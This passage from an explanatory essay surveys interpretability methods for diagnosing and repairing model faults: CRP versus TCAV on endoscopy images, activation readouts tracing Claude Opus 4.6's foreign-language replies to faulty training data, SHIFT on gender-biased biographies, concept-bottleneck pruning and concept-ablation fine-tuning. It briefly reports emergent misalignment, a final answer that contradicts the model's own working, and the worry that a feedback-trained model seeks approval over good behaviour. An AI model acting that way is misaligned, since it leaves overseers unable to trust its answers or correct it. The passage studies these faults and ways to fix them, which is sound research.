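An overseer can also test the right concept and get a misleading result. Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, studied a network that classifies images from inside the digestive tract as normal or abnormal. Medical instruments appear in both kinds of image, so they shouldn't affect the answer. A TCAV test showed no significant effect, but a second method, concept relevance propagation (CRP), pointed to one. CRP traces an answer back to single units of the network and maps where in the image each one responded. Its results suggested that the network treated instruments as a sign of a normal image.

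To check, Storås and colleagues cut instruments out of some images and pasted them into others. Accuracy fell from 94.3 to 78.3 percent on abnormal images and rose from 94.9 to 96.7 percent on normal ones. Some pasted instruments may have covered signs of disease, which would also lower accuracy on abnormal images. But this wouldn't explain the small rise on normal ones, so the network probably did use the shortcut.

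Both methods started from the concept "instrument", and the researchers used the TCAV directions to choose which units to examine with CRP. The disagreement therefore came from how the methods measure a concept's effect. Storås and colleagues suggest that TCAV's direction may have been an incomplete or skewed estimate. CRP, however, works only if single units represent the concepts of interest.

CRP also revealed cues that nobody had set out to test. The network associated disease with instruments marked "20", and it relied on a unit that responded to black edges and text. Storås and colleagues had already cropped their images because early experiments suggested that the network reacted to black corners, but this fix seems to have been incomplete.

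Five experienced gastroenterologists reviewed the explanations. Three had a positive impression of the TCAV scores, but only two liked the CRP heatmaps, which several found too complex for clinical use. The TCAV scores matched what doctors would expect, and one participant thought they could show whether a model attends to the right patterns. In this case, that check would have passed a model that relied on a shortcut. Another participant didn't want explanations during procedures at all and thought they were more useful to scientists.

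The doctors were good at interpreting patterns that nobody had named. One plot grouped images that the network handled in similar ways, and polyps dyed blue formed their own group. A participant pointed out that computer tools often count one polyp as several when its appearance changes during a procedure. Storås and colleagues think their network has this problem too. The software had separated the blue polyps without help, but it took someone who knew the procedure to see why this mattered.

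### From replies in Russian to faulty training data

Some faults are obvious, but their causes are hard to find. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read natural language autoencoder (NLA) descriptions of the model's activations in such conversations. The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was really a native speaker of another language, such as Russian.

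In one conversation, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The word doesn't seem to explain the reply, because the descriptions referred to Russian before it appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers then looked at five conversations that had ended in five different languages. In each, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the reply and hardly ever mentioned any other foreign language, so a general tendency to mention languages couldn't explain the result.

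The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language. A model can do well on such examples by guessing the user's first language from subtle cues. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

The concept "the user's native language" helped with the diagnosis but isn't needed for the repair. Someone who has found the faulty pairs can delete them or translate the replies. Suppressing a direction for "the user is Russian" would be a worse repair, because it wouldn't fix the fault for other languages and might harm the model's answers to people who write in Russian.

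It is harder to tell how much the readout contributed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they can hardly imagine what question, set in advance, would have led them to the same observation. Yet Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found that older Claude models could often guess the suggested cause from a description of the behaviour alone. A program that flags training examples whose prompt and reply are in different languages would also have found these pairs, once someone thought to run it.

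In another case, Opus 4.6 kept giving 48 as the answer to a problem although its own working consistently led to 24. Before they used the NLA to investigate, the researchers suspected that the model had memorised maths problems with wrong answers.

### Switching off features that a person judges irrelevant

Correcting the training data is difficult if the data contain no exceptions to the spurious pattern. In an extreme case from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. The labels don't show whether the task is to classify profession or gender.

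Their method, SHIFT, removes the unwanted signal in four steps:

1. A program finds the sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that most affect the classifier's accuracy on the training data.
2. A person inspects each feature and judges whether it is relevant to the task.
3. The researchers switch off the features that the person judged irrelevant.
4. If they wish, they train the classifier further on the same data, with those features still off.

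The first step measures a feature's effect as

E = m(x with a = 0) − m(x)

where a is the feature's value on biography x, and m = −log p, with p the probability that the classifier gives to the right answer. If switching off a feature lowers p from 0.9 to 0.6, m rises from about 0.11 to 0.51, so E is about 0.41. Repeating this for every feature would take too long. Marks and colleagues therefore estimated the effects from the slope of m at ten points between the feature's actual value and zero.

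This left 67 features. To judge each one, they looked at the texts that activated it most and at the words whose probabilities changed most when they switched it off. They judged 55 irrelevant, including features that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
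|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features off, chosen by measured effect | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons off, chosen by measured effect | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Accuracy on gender is how often the classifier's answers match the person's gender, so 50 percent is ideal. SHIFT removed nearly all of the bias, and after further training the classifier performed nearly as well as one trained on balanced data.

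The fourth row is the most useful comparison for judging whether concepts are needed, because nobody had to understand the features. A program chose which ones to switch off by how much each contributed to predicting gender on the balanced data. Human judgement did equally well on average and better in the worst group, without using any balanced data. But the program's choice wasn't the best possible, because it selected features only by their effect on gender predictions and may have switched off some that also helped predict profession.

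Marks and colleagues also tried to apply SHIFT to single neurons instead of SAE features. They gave up because they could interpret almost none of the neurons and so couldn't judge which to remove. But switching off neurons also worked much less well than switching off features when a program made both choices, so poor readability wasn't the neurons' only problem.

The main weakness is that the researchers judged the features themselves and knew that the unwanted signal was gender. The method doesn't require this knowledge, but the experiment can't show how well an overseer would do without it. The experiment also used a very small language model and only two professions.

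Later work has mostly improved the method on the same biography task. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) replaced the general SAE with a specialised one and reports a 12.5 percent increase in accuracy for the worst-performing group. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) obtained similar accuracy in three language models with fewer features and much less computing time. Neither result shows whether people can spot a signal they don't expect.

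### People pruning concepts

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou tested this in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) with people who didn't know what was wrong. Their method turns an existing network into a concept bottleneck model (CBM) by measuring how far the network's activation points along each concept's direction, then predicting the answer from a weighted sum of these values. Setting a concept's weight to zero changes the model's answers for all images, whereas an intervention in an ordinary CBM applies to a single case.

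Thirty machine learning practitioners and researchers each edited models for nine tasks. In one task, every training photograph of a keyboard also contained a cat, but none of the test photographs of keyboards did. For the affected class, participants saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights and chose which to remove. They didn't know about the spurious correlation, and they didn't see the model's accuracy until they had finished. On average, they removed 3.65 concepts in 34 seconds.

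| Change to the model | Accuracy on the affected class |
|---|---|
| None | 62.0% |
| Random concepts removed | 60.4% |
| Concepts removed by people | 71.9% |
| Concepts removed by measured effect | 74.0% |
| Further training on photographs like those in the test | 82.4% |

Each of the 30 participants raised the model's average accuracy across the nine tasks, though only eight raised it in every task. The comparison with random removal is especially informative because it removed the same number of concepts from the same list as each participant did. If the list had shown "feature 1" to "feature 10", participants would have had little besides the size of the weights to guide their choices, and might have done no better than random removal. These results are some of the best evidence that familiar names help people correct a model.

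These participants did much better than the unwarned people in the study by Adebayo and colleagues, probably because their task was easier. They knew they were supposed to remove something and had a short list to choose from. It's easier to recognise "cat" as a strange reason for "keyboard" than to think of cats unprompted. A list can't help in this way if it leaves out the real cause, as it might leave out a blurred background.

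Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured accuracy only on the affected class, so the study doesn't show whether the edits harmed the model's answers for other classes. Removing a concept can also leave a class's weights out of balance with those of other classes. In a separate test with ten known spurious concepts, such as dogs in photographs of tables, setting the spurious concept's weight to zero raised accuracy only from 65.6 to 68.6 percent. When the researchers also scaled up the remaining positive weights to restore the original total, accuracy reached 75.0 percent. For example, if "dog" has a weight of 3 and two other concepts have weights of 1 and 2, the edit removes "dog" and doubles the other two weights.

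The same edit raised accuracy only to 71.3 percent in a version of the model that also receives unnamed information from the network. Some information about dogs presumably still affected the answer through this unnamed information. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) therefore adds a second step after removal, retraining the model to align its reasoning with the expert's choices.

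### Removing directions during training

A model can also pick up a fault while it learns something new. Training a language model on a narrow task can make it behave harmfully in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues warn in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that this can be hard to detect from the training data alone, so searching for bad examples, as in the Russian case, may not be enough.

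Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, instead remove directions for unwanted concepts from the activations throughout training, using the same kind of subtraction as the removal test for probes. The model then can't reduce its errors by making more use of those directions, so it has to learn the task another way. On a task that causes emergent misalignment, this made misaligned answers about ten times rarer without making the model worse at the task. The researchers didn't change the training data or add examples of the behaviour they wanted.

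The subtraction works for any direction, named or not, but choosing which directions to remove involves a concept. Removing every direction that strongly affects the answer would be risky, because some of them will represent good reasons for it. A feature for a person's sex is relevant to their risk of breast cancer but not to whether they are a professor. An overseer can't tell which case applies from the feature's activations and measured effect, because that depends on the task. Adebayo and colleagues make the same point about shortcuts in medical images, where they think only someone with domain expertise can ultimately determine that a signal is spurious.

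### Repairs that need no named concept

If the training data contain exceptions to a spurious pattern, a model can often unlearn the pattern without anyone identifying it. Suppose 95 out of 100 ducks in the training photographs are on water, and a classifier that relies on water misclassifies the five on lawns. A program can give each misclassified photograph 19 times the weight of the others and train the classifier again. The five ducks on lawns then count as much as the 95 on water, so relying on water no longer helps. However, the program would also give extra weight to photographs with wrong labels.

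Marks and colleagues list many methods that reweight the data, train for the worst-performing group or edit out unwanted information. They note that nearly all of these need labelled data in which the unwanted signal predicts the answer less well than the intended one. If the data contains 100 ducks on water and none on lawns, the classifier makes no errors that could reveal the problem, and there are no examples of ducks on lawns to give more weight.

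Where researchers had suitable data, retraining worked at least as well as removing concepts. In the keyboard study, further training on photographs like those in the test improved accuracy by 20.4 points, compared with 9.9 points from human pruning. In the biography study, training on balanced data gave 91.9 percent accuracy in the worst group, compared with 89.0 percent for SHIFT with further training. The concept methods had no access to such data, so neither comparison is quite fair.

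The two kinds of data also require different knowledge. To balance the biographies, someone had to think of gender and record it for each person, whereas retraining the keyboard classifier only required collecting photographs from the place where people would use it and labelling the keyboards. The second approach can fix a fault that nobody has noticed, provided the new photographs contain exceptions and someone can label them correctly. For example, a model that needs a cat to recognise a keyboard will get photographs of keyboards without cats wrong, and its answers won't match the labels.

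For some faults, correct labels are unavailable. Marks and colleagues mention the worry that a language model trained on human feedback could learn to seek its overseer's approval instead of behaving well. If the overseer approves of everything that looks good to her, approval and good behaviour predict her ratings equally well, and more of her ratings won't distinguish them. She would then have to look at what the model relies on and judge whether it is a good reason, which requires understanding what it represents.
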